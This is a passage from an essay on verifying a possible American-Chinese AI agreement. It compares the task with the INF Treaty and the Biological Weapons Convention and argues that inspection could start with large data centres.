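The stakes were also lower for the INF Treaty. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have let either dominate the other. Neither country gave up anything it could have sold, whereas AI developers would be holding back their main product. A country that feared a decisive strategic advantage might also think it could lose everything through a single undetected breach. It would want much better verification than the INF Treaty provided, and would have to negotiate it faster. The missile talks began in 1981 and took six years, including an interruption when the Soviets walked out.

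Research on better algorithms is harder to inspect, as is research on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after signing it. The same laboratory equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same computers can run safety research or build a more dangerous AI. An American-Chinese agreement would therefore do better to start with large data centres, where inspectors have something to count. Within their own countries, governments could also try to limit how much research AI does, because evaluators can talk to staff and courts can order a company to hand over its records.
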